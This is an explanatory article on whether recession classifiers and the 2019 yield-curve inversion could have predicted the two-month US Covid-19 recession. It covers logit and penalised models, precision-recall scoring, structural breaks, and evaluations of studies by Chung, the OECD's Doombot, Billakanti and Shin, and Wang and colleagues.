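# Could economic indicators have predicted the Covid-19 recession? Exogenous shocks and structural breaks in forecasting

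## The 2020 recession, recession models and the meaning of a break

The Covid-19 recession was a contraction of the United States economy in March and April 2020, caused by a new virus and by what governments, firms and households did to avoid infection. For decades economists have built models that estimate the probability of a recession from interest rates, production, employment and other indicators. Most of the recessions in their data grew out of credit, inflation or monetary policy. A pandemic is a different sort of cause, so it is unclear whether any of the usual indicators could have warned of this recession, or what forecasters should do once such an event has disrupted the patterns in the data.

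### Dates and size

The accepted dates of US recessions come from the Business Cycle Dating Committee of the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private research organisation whose chronology of US business cycles goes back to 1854. NBER defines a recession as a marked fall in activity that reaches most of the economy and lasts more than a few months. The committee weighs depth, breadth and duration together, and an extreme result on one can partly offset a weak result on another.

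NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Committee Announcement June 8, 2020* (2020) placed the peak of activity in February 2020, ending a 128-month expansion, the longest on record. NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Committee Announcement July 19, 2021* (2021) placed the trough in April 2020. By NBER's convention, the peak month belongs to the expansion and the trough month to the recession, so the recession consists of March and April 2020. The previous shortest recession, in 1980, lasted six months. Although two months is hardly "more than a few", the committee called the episode a recession because the fall was so deep and widespread.

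The recession was therefore already over when the committee announced the peak, and the committee took another thirteen months to announce that it had ended. Such delays are normal. According to *Real-time Prediction of the Great Recession and the Covid-19 Recession* (Chung, 2023), the committee has taken between 4 and 12 months to announce peaks since 1980, and between 8 and 21 months to announce troughs. It waits so that it will not have to revise its dates later.

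The US lost about 22 million payroll jobs in the two months, roughly one in seven. *The Employment Situation* (2020), the Bureau of Labor Statistics release of 8 May, put the April loss at 20.5 million. Leisure and hospitality lost 7.7 million jobs, nearly half its workforce. Unemployment rose from 4.4 percent in March to 14.7 percent in April, the highest rate in a monthly series that starts in 1948. Even that was probably too low, because interviewers had recorded many laid-off people as employed but absent from work. Counting them as unemployed would have added almost five percentage points.

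The Bureau of Economic Analysis's *Gross Domestic Product (Third Estimate), Corporate Profits (Revised), and GDP by Industry* (2020) put the fall in second-quarter output at 31.4 percent, expressed as an annual rate. An annual rate is the total change if the quarter's pace continued for a year. The fall within the quarter was about 9 percent. Including the smaller first-quarter drop, output fell about 10 percent from the end of 2019. The bureau's *Gross Domestic Product, 2nd Quarter 2025 (Third Estimate), GDP by Industry* (2025) puts the two-quarter fall slightly lower, at about 9 percent, or an annual rate of 17.4 percent.

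### How a recession classifier works

A recession classifier is a model that turns indicators into a probability that a given month is, or will be, in recession. The standard version is the logit model. Let $y_t$ equal 1 if month $t$ is a recession month and 0 if it is not, let $p_t$ be the probability that $y_t = 1$, and let $x_{t-h}$ be the list of indicators $h$ months earlier. In Chung's notation the model is

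$$\ln\left(\frac{p_t}{1-p_t}\right) = x_{t-h}'\beta, \qquad\text{so that}\qquad p_t = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x_{t-h}'\beta}}.$$

The expression $x_{t-h}'\beta$ is a constant plus a weighted sum of the indicators. It can take any value, and the second formula converts it to a number between 0 and 1. Estimation chooses the weights $\beta$ that make the historical sequence of recessions and expansions most probable.

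The best-known indicator is the term spread, a long-term government bond yield minus a short-term one. *Predicting Recessions Using the Yield Curve*, a note from the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, uses the 10-year yield minus the 3-month yield; Chung uses the 5-year minus the 3-month. The yield curve is inverted when the spread is negative, usually because the central bank has raised short-term rates to restrain the economy while investors expect lower rates later. For example, a model could use the spread as its only indicator, with a made-up constant of −1 and a made-up weight of −1.5. A spread of 2 percentage points would then give a weighted sum of −4 and a recession probability of about 2 percent, while a spread of −0.5 points would give a sum of −0.25 and a probability of about 44 percent.

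The formula does not represent causes. A reading of 44 percent means, roughly, that recession followed in 44 out of 100 past months with similar indicators. A virus can raise the probability of recession in a given month only by moving one of the indicators $h$ months earlier.

In practice it has to do so earlier still, because figures are published with a lag and the forecaster's information set includes only those already published. The forecast horizon is the time between the day of the forecast and the date being forecast. A nowcast is an estimate of the present month or quarter, made before the official figures appear. In Chung's set-up the forecaster works on the first of each month with figures from two months before, so the newest figures in November 2006 are those for September. A nowcast therefore extends two months beyond the newest figures, and a twelve-month forecast extends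 fourteen. On the same timetable, a forecaster at the start of April 2020 would have had the figures for February, when the expansion peaked. The March figures would have come at the start of May, after the last month of the recession. Share prices and weekly claims for unemployment insurance are available sooner.

First figures are also rough. Real-time data are data as statisticians first published them, before later revisions, and a fair test of a forecasting model has to use them. BLS first put the job loss of March 2020 at 701,000. It raised that estimate to 881,000 a month later and to 1.4 million when it published the May figures, twice the first number. BEA revised its figure for second-quarter output much less in relation to its size, from an annual rate of −32.9 percent to −31.7 percent in *Gross Domestic Product, 2nd Quarter 2020 (Second Estimate)* (2020) and then to −31.4 percent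 in September.

The recession dates are part of the information set too. Chung uses the dates known at the time and assumes that the last known state continues until NBER announces a new one. Under that rule, March and April 2020 counted as expansion until 8 June. From then until July 2021, each new month counted as recession, although the economy had been growing since May 2020. A model re-estimated at the start of January 2021 would have been trained on eight months wrongly labelled as recession, May to December 2020. Chung concedes that the announcement lags may bias the estimates and checks the results with two other ways of labelling the months NBER had not yet classified.

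### Scoring a rare event

A forecaster turns a probability into a signal by setting a threshold, traditionally 0.5. Because recessions are infrequent, many authors use a lower one. Chung bases the threshold on how serious each kind of error is, treating a missed recession as worse than a false alarm. Each month then falls into one of four cells, depending on whether the model signalled a recession and whether one occurred. The counts below are calculated from the rates Chung reports for one model, forecasting one month ahead from November 2006 to October 2021.

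| | Model signals recession | Model signals no recession | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recession month | 17 hits | 3 misses | 20 |
| Expansion month | 10 false alarms | 150 correct negatives | 160 |

Sensitivity is the share of recession months that the model classifies correctly, 17 out of 20, or 0.85. Specificity is the share of expansion months that it classifies correctly, 150 out of 160, or 0.94. Precision is the share of its recession signals that are correct, 17 out of 27, or 0.63. Eighteen of the twenty recession months belong to the Great Recession of 2007–09, so a model could miss both March and April 2020 and still reach a sensitivity of 0.90.

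These three numbers depend on the threshold. To avoid relying on a single threshold, one can plot a curve across all values from 0 to 1. The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots sensitivity against the false alarm rate, which is one minus specificity. The area under it is the chance that a randomly chosen recession month gets a higher probability than a randomly chosen expansion month. It is 0.5 for guesswork and 1 for a perfect ranking. The precision-recall curve plots precision against sensitivity, also called recall. Guesswork gives an area equal to the share of recession months in the sample. Chung puts this value at about 0.2, which looks too high. The test period has 20 recession months in 180, so it should be 0.11.

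For the model in the table, the area under the ROC curve is 0.93 and the area under the precision-recall curve is 0.56. The gap comes largely from the rarity of recessions. If there were ten times as many expansion months and the model made false alarms at the same rate, sensitivity, specificity and the ROC curve would not change. But there would be 100 false alarms to 17 hits, and precision would drop from 0.63 to 0.15. Lahiri and Yang (2023), in *ROC and PRC Approaches to Evaluate Recession Forecasts*, attribute the difference between the two curves to this imbalance combined with forecast bias. Using the yield curve as an example, they find that the ROC curve can exaggerate how well an indicator predicts recessions.

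The Brier score needs no threshold either. It is the average squared distance between the probability and what happened,

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(p_t-y_t)^2,$$

where $T$ is the number of months. Lower is better, and 0 is perfect. It has the same weakness with rare events. Over the 180 months of the table, a forecaster who announced an 11 percent chance of recession every single month would score 0.099, which looks excellent next to the 0.25 of someone who always said 50 percent, and that forecaster would have known nothing about timing. Likewise, never signalling a recession at all is right in 89 percent of the months.

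NBER's chronology lists twelve recessions between late 1948 and April 2020, with 124 months of recession in all, about one month in seven. Because the months within a recession resemble each other, they provide less evidence than 124 independent cases would. Chung's datasets, with 25 indicators, contain between 2.6 and 3.9 recession months per indicator, while a common rule of thumb is at least ten. With so few cases, a model can fit the past by accident, which is why researchers are interested in methods that shrink the weights towards zero, like the one behind the table, and in small models built on the term spread alone. The Boston Fed note adds that causes differ from one recession to the next, so an indicator that drove one may be useless for another.

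### Shock, outlier and structural break

The claims that the pandemic was a shock, that it produced outliers and that it broke the models are separate, though people often treat them as one. An exogenous shock is an event that affects the economy and whose cause lies outside the relations a forecasting model describes, so whether an event is exogenous depends on the model. A pandemic is exogenous to a logit on the term spread but would not be to a model of epidemics. An outlier is an extreme observation, whatever its cause. The US gained something like 200,000 jobs in an ordinary month around 2019 and lost about a hundred times as many in April 2020, which makes the April figure an outlier.

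A structural break is a lasting change in the relations or averages that a model has estimated. In the logit model, it would mean that the true weights $\beta$ are no longer what they were. When the thing that changes is the average level of a variable, the break is a location shift. Suppose a variable $y$ normally varies around an average $\mu$ with random noise $\varepsilon$, and something of size $\delta$ happens in month $T$. Then

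$$\text{outlier:}\quad y_t=\mu+\delta\,1(t=T)+\varepsilon_t, \qquad \text{location shift:}\quad y_t=\mu+\delta\,1(t\ge T)+\varepsilon_t,$$

where $1(\cdot)$ equals 1 when the condition in the brackets holds and 0 otherwise. In month $T$ itself the two equations give exactly the same observation. Only the months that follow can tell them apart.

The pandemic produced an outlier but little lasting change in some variables, including US output growth. Growth had an enormous fall and rebound, but BEA's average for 2019 to 2024 is 2.4 percent a year, much like the pace of the expansion before the pandemic.

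The federal funds rate, the short-term rate that the Federal Reserve steers, is an example of a break without an outlier. The Fed cut it to nearly zero in March 2020, which was not an extreme value because the rate had been there for seven years after 2008. But when the rate can hardly go lower, the Fed turns to other tools, and the rate no longer measures how much the Fed is doing. Its relation to the rest of the economy therefore changes for as long as it stays at its floor. The Boston Fed note ends its estimation sample in 2009 for this reason.

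Working from home shows both an outlier and a location shift. It shot up in the spring of 2020 (the outlier), then fell back and settled well above its 2019 level (the location shift).

A structural break can be very hard to distinguish from a temporary disturbance while it is happening. BLS cannot observe businesses opening and closing in real time, so it estimates their net effect on jobs with a model that relies on a fairly stable relation between openings and closings. In April 2020 it judged that this relation no longer held and changed the model. Whether this was a break or one very strange month depended on how long the disturbance would last, which nobody knew in May 2020.

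### Date, likelihood and recognition

Whether anyone could have predicted the recession may depend on how prediction is defined: as foreseeing the recession's date, foreseeing its likelihood, or recognising it early.

To predict the date of the recession, a forecaster in 2019 would have had to know from economic data that an outbreak would close much of the economy the following March. The yield curve did invert in 2019, but the inversion may have had nothing to do with the recession that followed.

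Likelihood is a more modest matter. The hazard rate is the probability that an event happens in a given period if it has not happened yet. If the hazard of a severe pandemic were 2 percent a year (a number for illustration only), the chance of at least one in ten years would be $1-0.98^{10}$, or 18 percent. Evidence for such a number comes from the history of disease, and the term spread has no bearing on it. Economic conditions can still matter for what follows a shock: the Boston Fed note points out that slow growth leaves an economy more vulnerable to one. With $\lambda$ for the hazard, $q$ for the chance of recession if the shock comes and $r$ for the chance if it does not, the probability of a recession is

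$$p=\lambda q+(1-\lambda)r.$$

A classifier that has learned from ordinary recessions mostly estimates $r$, the probability of recession without an outside shock. If $r$ is 15 percent and the shock would make recession certain, a 2 percent hazard of the shock raises the total probability to 16.7 percent. A forecaster who knew the hazard exactly would therefore hardly have changed the forecast for 2020, though the same knowledge could matter a great deal to someone deciding how many masks to stockpile.

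Early recognition begins once the shock has struck. The two official job surveys ask about the week or pay period that includes the 12th of the month, so the March figures did not capture the collapse in the second half of March, as NBER noted in June. New claims for unemployment insurance, however, had already reached unprecedented levels by late March. A forecaster who concluded in the last week of March that a recession had begun would have been about ten weeks ahead of the official announcement.

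## What classifiers trained on earlier recessions said about 2020

To check whether the usual indicators warned of a recession, economists can estimate a classifier on the data that existed at some earlier date, compute the probability of a recession in a later month, then move forward one month and repeat. Using this method, Chung concluded that the Great Recession was largely predictable and that the Covid recession was not predictable to any extent.

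### A real-time test of two recessions

Chung's 25 predictors cover output, incomes, jobs, housing, money, prices, interest rates, corporate bond yields and share prices. They come from 194 monthly vintages (snapshots of the data as they stood in a given month), with observations back to February 1967. For each of the 180 months from November 2006 to October 2021, Chung re-estimates five kinds of logit model on the data available at the time and makes forecasts at five horizons.

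The plain logit works poorly with so many predictors. The one-month-ahead model uses each predictor at three lags, which makes 75 weights, but the training data contain only about 65 to 100 recession months. With so few recession months per weight, some combination of predictors may perfectly separate them from the other months. If one does, the fit keeps improving as the weights grow, so there is no best set of weights, and the estimated probabilities jump between almost 0 and almost 1.

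Penalised models prevent this by charging for large weights. If $\ln L(\beta)$ measures how well the weights $\beta$ fit the past, the two basic versions choose the weights that maximise

$$\text{ridge:}\quad \ln L(\beta)-\kappa\sum_i\beta_i^2, \qquad \text{LASSO:}\quad \ln L(\beta)-\kappa\sum_i|\beta_i|,$$

where $\kappa$ sets the size of the penalty. Under ridge, the cost of a little extra weight vanishes as the weight approaches zero, so every predictor stays in the model, most of them with little influence. Under the LASSO, a little extra weight costs the same however small the weight already is, and a predictor that adds too little to the fit gets a weight of exactly zero. The elastic net mixes the two penalties.

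Chung chooses $\kappa$ by cross-validation, trying many values and keeping the one that works best on data left out of the estimation. Each trial uses a block of 24 consecutive years, estimating the model on the earlier part and checking it on the later part. Before the Great Recession, the longest stretch from the start of one recession to the end of the next was about 12 years, so both parts of a block should contain a recession.

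The same procedure sets the threshold above which a probability counts as a recession signal. With $N_R$ recession months and $N_E$ expansion months in the sample, Chung gives each missed recession month a cost of $1/(2N_R)$ and each false alarm a cost of $1/(2N_E)$. The total cost is then

$$\frac{\text{misses}}{2N_R}+\frac{\text{false alarms}}{2N_E}=\frac{1}{2}\left(\text{miss rate}+\text{false alarm rate}\right).$$

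Chung counts one missed recession month as heavily as six false alarms because expansions have lasted about six times as long as recessions. Chung then finds the threshold that minimizes the weighted errors in each block and averages those thresholds.

All the models except the plain logit use the same weighting in the estimation itself, which inflates their recession probabilities. If each recession month counts six times as much as an expansion month, the estimated odds of recession are about six times too high, and a reading of 50 percent corresponds to a real frequency of about one in seven.

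The table below shows the area under the precision-recall curve for three of the models. The second column, worked out from Chung's timetable, gives the latest month whose data could affect the forecast for March 2020.

| Forecast | Newest data behind the March 2020 forecast | Plain logit | LASSO | Ridge | Recession months ridge caught, of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nowcast | January 2020 | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.53 | 17 |
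| 1 month ahead | December 2019 | 0.24 | 0.40 | 0.56 | 17 |
| 3 months ahead | October 2019 | 0.17 | 0.38 | 0.52 | 16 |
| 6 months ahead | July 2019 | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.42 | 15 |
| 12 months ahead | January 2019 | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.39 | 11 |

One month ahead, ridge caught 17 of the 18 months of the Great Recession and neither month of the Covid recession.

Chung sets the score for guessing at 0.2 instead of 0.11, which makes the plain logit look worse than guessing at three and six months, when it was slightly better. Correcting this doesn't change the conclusion about 2020, because two months out of 20 hardly affect these scores.

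One of Chung's checks replaces NBER's dates with a chronology computed from payrolls, industrial production, income and sales. This raises the LASSO's area under the curve at twelve months from 0.36 to 0.89. Part of the rise comes from having more recession months to predict. The hit rates imply that the new chronology has 38 in the test period, which raises the area expected from guessing to 0.21.

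### What the two-month lag rules out

Chung applies a two-month lag to every predictor, even share prices, which are available the same day. The nowcast for March 2020 therefore used data only through January, and the nowcast for April used data only through February. Share prices fell steeply in March, but the March figure first entered the nowcast for May, when the recession was already over. The 25 predictors do not include new claims for unemployment insurance.

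The test shows that these models, using data up to February 2020, did not predict the recession. This is good evidence about whether the recession could have been foreseen, but not about whether it could have been recognized early, because the forecasts for March and April used no data from the weeks when recognition became possible. Testing early recognition would require rerunning the models and adding each data series as soon as it was published.

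The lag also makes the comparison with the Great Recession uneven. A one-month-ahead forecast uses data from three months before the month in question. For 15 of the 18 months of the Great Recession, those data came from the recession itself, when jobs and output were already falling. The Covid recession ended before any such data could arrive. A fairer comparison is with the first three months of the Great Recession, January to March 2008. Ridge missed only one of the 18 months, so it caught at least two of those three. The contrast between the two recessions remains, but it is now based on only three months of the Great Recession and two of the Covid recession.

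In another check, Chung stops re-estimating the model from the time NBER announces a recession until it announces the recession's end. The scores barely change, but this check could not have altered the forecasts for March and April 2020, because NBER did not announce the peak until June.

The LASSO selected the term spread in all 180 monthly models at every horizon. At the twelve-month horizon, the only other predictor it selected was residential investment, in 6 percent of the models. The coefficient on the spread rose and stayed high during the Great Recession, but it fell and stayed low around the Covid recession, although the spread had turned negative in 2019.

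Chung attributes the fall to the nature of the recession, arguing that the model gave the spread less weight because the data contained no such case. This cannot explain the fall in models estimated in early 2020, which had no data on the pandemic. A likelier cause is how months were labelled. Until June 2020, every month since the inversion was labelled as expansion, so the inversion looked like a false alarm, which lowers the spread's estimated weight.

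### No example and no measure of the cause

Chung's general explanation is that the training data contain no recession caused by a pandemic. This is true but combines two obstacles, and more data would remove only one of them.

Suppose that the records went back much further and contained twenty severe pandemics. Let $S$ stand for the arrival of a pandemic, $\lambda$ for its hazard rate and $x$ for the readings of the indicators. By Bayes' rule,

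$$\frac{P(S\mid x)}{P(\text{no }S\mid x)}=\frac{P(x\mid S)}{P(x\mid \text{no }S)}\times\frac{\lambda}{1-\lambda}.$$

The first fraction on the right compares how common the readings are before a pandemic with how common they are at other times. If the emergence of a virus is unrelated to payrolls or bond yields, this fraction equals 1, and the odds stay at $\lambda/(1-\lambda)$ whatever the indicators show. Data on twenty pandemics would allow a decent estimate of the hazard, but the classifier would still give the same chance of a pandemic in March 2020 as in March 2018.

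Suppose someone had added a predictor that measured the cause, such as the number of people infected with a new respiratory virus, to the short records that exist. It would have been zero throughout the training period. Because it never varied, it could not have improved the fit, so ridge and LASSO would both have given it a weight of zero, and the forecasts made in February 2020 would not have changed. Someone with knowledge from outside the data, most likely an epidemiologist, would have had to supply the weight.

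A classifier can detect a recession with a new kind of cause if that cause moves the usual predictors early enough. Chung groups the Great Recession with earlier recessions that followed high inflation and tight monetary policy, but no US recession since 1967 had involved a financial collapse on that scale. The models still detected nearly all of it. The collapse of 2008 came after a long decline in housing and an inverted yield curve, and both were among the predictors.

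The OECD's Doombot shows how a model can improve after a new kind of crisis. The algorithm selects a small probit model, a close relative of the logit, for each of 20 countries and each of the next eight quarters. It tries many combinations of variables and rejects those whose weights have economically implausible signs. Most of the selected models contain fewer than three variables.

*Doombot* (Chalaux and Turner, 2023) reports that its algorithm gave a clear early warning of the 2008 financial crisis, with some false alarms just before, and did less well on the euro area crisis that followed. After the euro crisis, the algorithm selected the spread between euro area government bond yields more often. It could do so because the spread was already among its candidate variables and had moved with the crisis. The other candidates are variables such as credit, house prices, share prices, interest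 rates, oil prices and business activity. None of the candidates measures an epidemic, so the algorithm could not learn in the same way after 2020.

The evidence on how Doombot itself performed in 2020 is indirect. *Doombot Recession Outlook* (Chalaux and Turner, 2023) discusses 2008 and the euro crisis in its review of past episodes but gives no result for the pandemic. Their *Doombot versus other machine-learning methods for evaluating recession risks in OECD countries* (2024) shows Doombot beating several standard methods, most clearly on 2008, but also gives no result for the pandemic. However, the *Doombot* paper describes the risk of a downturn in mid-2023 as the greatest and most widespread since the financial crisis. If so, Doombot's probabilities just before the pandemic must have been lower than those of 2023.

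### What a more flexible model can add

A logit combines its predictors in one weighted sum, so it cannot represent an inverted yield curve that matters only when credit is tight unless the researcher adds that combination by hand. Neural networks can learn such patterns from the data, and so can random forests, which average the results of many decision trees.

In *Predicting Economic Recessions Using Machine Learning Algorithms*, Nyman and Ormerod (2017) suggested that machine learning might provide the early warnings that professional forecasters had failed to give. In the main US survey of forecasters, the average prediction of output growth three quarters ahead had never been negative since the survey began in the late 1960s.

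By Bayes' rule, no algorithm, however flexible, could have extracted a warning from the indicators if they looked no different before the virus than at other times. Flexible models also need more data than recessions provide. In *Inside the black box* (2023), a companion study on neural networks, Chung notes that a large enough network can approximate almost any relation, but small samples have limited the use of networks in macroeconomics.

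Decision trees are also limited by the range of their training data. A tree sorts past months into groups by a series of cut-offs and gives each new month the average outcome of its group. A month with job losses many times larger than any before therefore falls into the same group as the worst months on record and gets the same prediction. *Can Machine Learning Catch the COVID-19 Recession?* (Goulet Coulombe, Marcellino and Stevanovic, 2021) points out that ordinary trees and forests cannot extrapolate, whereas some methods that add a linear component can. The limitation is serious when forecasting how far output will fall, but it does much less harm when classifying whether a month is in recession, because a month as bad as the worst on record almost certainly is.

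Billakanti and Shin (2025), in *At-Risk Transformation for U.S. Recession Prediction*, make deliberate use of this kind of cut-off. They replace each predictor with a variable that can only be 0 or 1:

$$z_{it}=1\left(s_i\,\bar{x}_{it}\le Q_i(\tau)\right).$$

Here $\bar{x}_{it}$ is the reading of predictor $i$ in month $t$. The main version uses a single month, but the reading can also be an average over several months. The sign $s_i$ is $+1$ for predictors that fall in bad times and $-1$ for those that rise, such as unemployment. $Q_i(\tau)$ is the level below which a share $\tau$ of the predictor's past readings lie. The new variable equals 1 when the predictor is "at risk", meaning that its reading is unusually weak compared with its own history.

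Billakanti and Shin use the same value of $\tau$ for all predictors. To set it, they find how low each predictor's typical reading in the recessions before 1990 ranked among all its readings, then take the median of these ranks across predictors.

The transformation codes both the job loss of April 2020 and a moderately bad month as 1, which keeps outliers from distorting the forecast but discards the size of the fall. The forecast depends on which indicators are weak and how long they have been weak.

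Billakanti and Shin feed 122 transformed monthly series into a ridge logit and forecast every month from January 1990 to December 2024. They compare it with models that use the original series, including XGBoost, a method that builds trees one after another, each correcting the errors of the last. These are the areas under the precision-recall curve:

| Model | 3 months ahead | 6 months ahead | 12 months ahead |
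|---|---|---|---|
| At-risk, 122 series, ridge logit | 0.72 | 0.37 | 0.40 |
| Original series, ridge logit | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| Original series, XGBoost | 0.58 | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| At-risk, 10 standard indicators | 0.72 | 0.49 | 0.45 |
| At-risk, 8 indicators of the real economy | 0.54 | 0.24 | 0.11 |

They calculate that guessing would score 0.086, based on 36 recession months in 420. But the error rates they report separately for recessions and expansions imply about 40 recession months, which is the total if each peak month counts as recession. Guessing would then score 0.095, and the Covid recession would have three months, February to April 2020. With either count, eight indicators of jobs, production, income, housing and sales are almost useless for predicting recessions a year ahead.

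The at-risk model's advantage comes from recession months, where its average squared error three months ahead is 0.22, against 0.51 for XGBoost. In expansions it does slightly worse, 0.031 against 0.015. The estimates are imprecise because the test includes only four recessions, and the 0.72 has a confidence interval from 0.41 to 0.90. When Billakanti and Shin resample the data, XGBoost beats the at-risk model only 2 percent of the time for forecasts three months ahead, but about a third of the time for forecasts six and twelve months ahead.

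The evidence on 2020 is limited. Billakanti and Shin report that, three months ahead, the at-risk probability rose above XGBoost's before all four recessions, including the one in 2020. But XGBoost's probabilities hardly move during expansions, so the at-risk probability could exceed them and still be low. They give no probability for 2020, and they name only the recessions of 1990, 2001 and 2008 as examples of a spike. A three-month-ahead forecast for March 2020 uses data only up to December 2019, so any rise in it reflected the state of the economy in 2019.

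The Philadelphia Fed's summary of the paper names interest rates and the labour market as the main contributors to predicting all four recessions, but this does not show that labour market figures helped to warn of the Covid recession. The contributions measure the size of the model's weights, regardless of what the indicators showed at the time. The labour market's share was 27 percent before the 1990, 2008 and 2020 recessions and 28 percent before the 2001 recession, and its 2020 share would have been the same if the model had given no warning.

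Billakanti and Shin, unlike Chung, use revised data and do not account for publication delays. Revisions can matter a great deal just before a recession, as Chalaux, Turner and Cassimon (2025) found when they tested a newer version of Doombot in *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds to Assess Recession Risks in OECD Countries*. In the data available in June 2008, seven countries whose output had fallen in the first quarter still appeared to be growing. Using the revised figures raised the predicted recession probability for those countries by 15 to 30 percentage points.

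### A reported early warning

*Economic Recession Prediction Using Deep Neural Network* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2021) reports that a neural network identified both recessions in its test period, including the Covid recession, one or two months ahead. The network was trained on 14 monthly series from 1959 to 1991, tuned on 1992 to 2003 and tested on January 2004 to June 2020. It takes six months of data at a time, along with the change in each series and the change in that change. In the test it caught 73 percent of recession months, and 88 percent of its recession signals were correct. A probit model on the same data caught none of the recession months.

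The network's timing is less impressive than it looks. The network classifies each month using that same month's data, so the main test is closer to recognizing a recession than to forecasting one. The test also ignores publication delays. A signal for January 2020 needs January's figures, many of which came out during February, and by then most of a one-month lead had gone.

Wang and colleagues count February to June 2020 as recession, presumably because NBER had not yet announced the trough, but three of those five months belong to expansions by NBER's final dates. By April the network already had data from the collapse, so classifying April, May and June as recession required no foresight.

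Wang and colleagues also tested the network with a real lead, training it to predict recession three months ahead. It identified 14 percent of the recession months in their test period, or about three of 23, while a simpler network identified 40 percent. They still call their model the best performer. It leads on overall accuracy and, by one point, on a combined score for expansion months, but a model that never predicted a recession would also do well on both. They conclude that the model predicted the recessions six months before their official dates, but none of their reported results supports a lead that long.

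The main result may also be partly due to a lucky choice of a six-month window. The share of recession months caught drops to 22 percent with four months of data, 17 percent with eight, and zero with twelve. Wang and colleagues say they compared window lengths on the tuning data. But their listed scores for six months are identical to the test scores on all seven measures, so they may have chosen the window that worked best on the two test recessions.

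If the network did give a signal in December 2019 or January 2020, the virus could not have caused it, because it had not yet affected any of the 14 US series. Wang and colleagues do not trace which series produced the signal, but they tested two of them and found that raising the yield on medium-grade (Baa) corporate bonds brings the signal forward, while raising industrial production delays it. The Baa yield fell from about 5 percent to below 4 during 2019, which should have delayed the signal.

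The network was therefore probably responding to the 2019 slowdown in manufacturing, perhaps together with the inverted yield curve. Six of the 14 series describe factories or goods production. One of them, the Institute for Supply Management's monthly manufacturing index, was below 50 from August to December 2019, which indicates contraction.

*Can Machine Learning Catch Economic Recessions Using Economic and Market Sentiments?* (2023) reports that Malladi (2022) examined 134 US series and found that 107 had little power to predict the Covid recession. Among the best predictors were average weekly hours in manufacturing and housing starts in the West. Shorter factory hours would fit the slowdown of 2019. But when 134 series are searched after the event for a match to a single two-month recession, some will fit by chance, and housing starts in one region may well be one of them.

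## Whether the yield-curve inversion of 2019 was a warning

The term spread, the only predictor that Chung's LASSO kept in every monthly model, turned negative in late May 2019, about nine months before the recession began. Judged by timing alone, the yield curve had predicted another recession, and some economists and investors count 2019 as a success. Others argue that bond yields cannot have predicted a virus.

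### Why inversions tend to come before recessions

A long-term bond yield is roughly the average short-term rate that investors expect over the life of the bond, plus a term premium, the extra return they want for tying up money for so long. If $r_t$ is today's 3-month rate, $\bar r_t^{\,e}$ the average 3-month rate that investors expect over the next ten years and $\theta_t$ the term premium, then

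$$\text{term spread}_t=(\bar r_t^{\,e}-r_t)+\theta_t.$$

The spread is negative when investors expect short-term rates to fall by more than the term premium.

The yield curve usually inverts because the central bank raises short-term rates, which also makes credit expensive and slows spending. An inversion thus reflects both tight policy, which may cause a recession, and expectations of later rate cuts, which imply a forecast of one. The curve can also invert without a rate rise, as the Boston Fed note *Predicting Recessions Using the Yield Curve* explains. Investors who fear a downturn buy long-term government bonds, whose prices tend to rise in bad times, and the buying pushes long yields down.

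Haubrich (2020), in *Does the Yield Curve Predict Output?*, traces the link between inversions and recessions to a 1965 study in which Kessel noticed that yield curves sloped downward only around business-cycle peaks. In 1991 Estrella and Hardouvelis used the yield spread in a probit model to predict recessions four quarters ahead. The spread kept its predictive power when they added short-term interest rates, so it reflected more than current monetary policy. The US curve has inverted before most recessions since 1953. Its best-known false alarm came in 1966, when growth slowed but the NBER recorded no recession. Haubrich finds the evidence less clear in other countries.

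None of these mechanisms involves a virus. In the summer of 2019, bond investors could have had views on tariffs, factory orders and the Fed, but not on a disease that doctors first noticed that December.

### The readings of 2019

The New York Fed's *Probability of US Recession Predicted by Treasury Spread* (2026) gives the coefficients of the best-known model, a probit estimated on data from 1959 to 2009:

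$$P(\text{recession in month } t+12)=\Phi(-0.533-0.633\times\text{spread}_t).$$

$\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability, much as the logit formula does. A spread of 2 percentage points gives a recession probability of about 4 percent, and a spread of zero gives 30 percent.

In August 2019 the model gave a 37.9 percent probability of recession in August 2020. Jones (2019), in *Despite Yield-Curve Inversions, Recession Appears a Long Way Off*, compared this with an average of 31.7 percent ahead of the previous three recessions. The probability had not reached 50 percent before any of those three, according to CNN's *Wall Street's favorite recession signal suggests the economy is in trouble*, so traders treated 38 percent as alarming.

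Menzie Chinn, an economist who writes for the blog Econbrowser, published several estimates of the probability of recession that summer. Econbrowser's *Estimated Recession Probabilities, August 2019* (2019) used the term spread alone and put the probability for July 2020 at 40 percent. In mid-August, Econbrowser (2019) put it at 47 percent for August 2020, assuming the spread stayed at its level from the first half of the month. Chinn noted that a 40 percent threshold would have signaled the last three recessions without a false alarm, but agreed with a reader that three recessions were a weak basis for a rule.

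| Source | Predictors | Month forecast | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York Fed model | Term spread | August 2020 | 38% |
| Econbrowser | Term spread | July 2020 | 40% |
| Econbrowser | Term spread, adjusted for term premium | July 2020 | 18% |
| Econbrowser | Term spread and corporate credit spread | July 2020 | 50% |
| Econbrowser | Term spread | August 2020 | 47% |
| Boston Fed note | Term spread | August and September 2020 | about 55% |
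| Boston Fed note | Term spread and monetary policy stance | August and September 2020 | about 30% |

Even the models that use only the term spread give recession probabilities ranging from 38 to 55 percent, partly because their data cover different periods. Chinn's mid-August model uses data starting in 1986, and the Boston Fed's uses data from 1966 to 2009.

Each figure is the probability that the economy will be in recession in one particular month. CNN described the 38 percent as the chance of a recession "over the next 12 months", which should be higher than the chance for a single month. Chinn pointed out that the chance of a recession at some time up to July 2020 was above 50 percent in the model with the credit spread.

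NBER dates the recession to March and April 2020 and counts July and August as months of expansion. The New York Fed's formula based its forecasts for March and April 2020 on the spreads of a year earlier, when the monthly average was still positive, so it gave a recession probability below 30 percent for each month. That was lower than its probability for August 2020. The curve predicted the recession only by a looser standard, such as a recession within a year or so of an inversion.

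### Reasons to discount the inversion

Some economists thought the 2019 inversion was a weaker signal than earlier ones. Jones noted that government bond yields were below zero in France, Germany, Japan and Switzerland, and that the US had the highest rates in the G7. Foreign buyers may have pushed down long US yields for reasons unrelated to the US outlook. Such buying lowers the term premium, $\theta_t$, which can invert the curve even if nobody expects a recession. Removing an estimate of the term premium lowered Chinn's recession probability from 40 to 18 percent. But the term premium is not observable. In October 2020, a premium-adjusted model on Econbrowser gave a peak probability of only about 4 percent.

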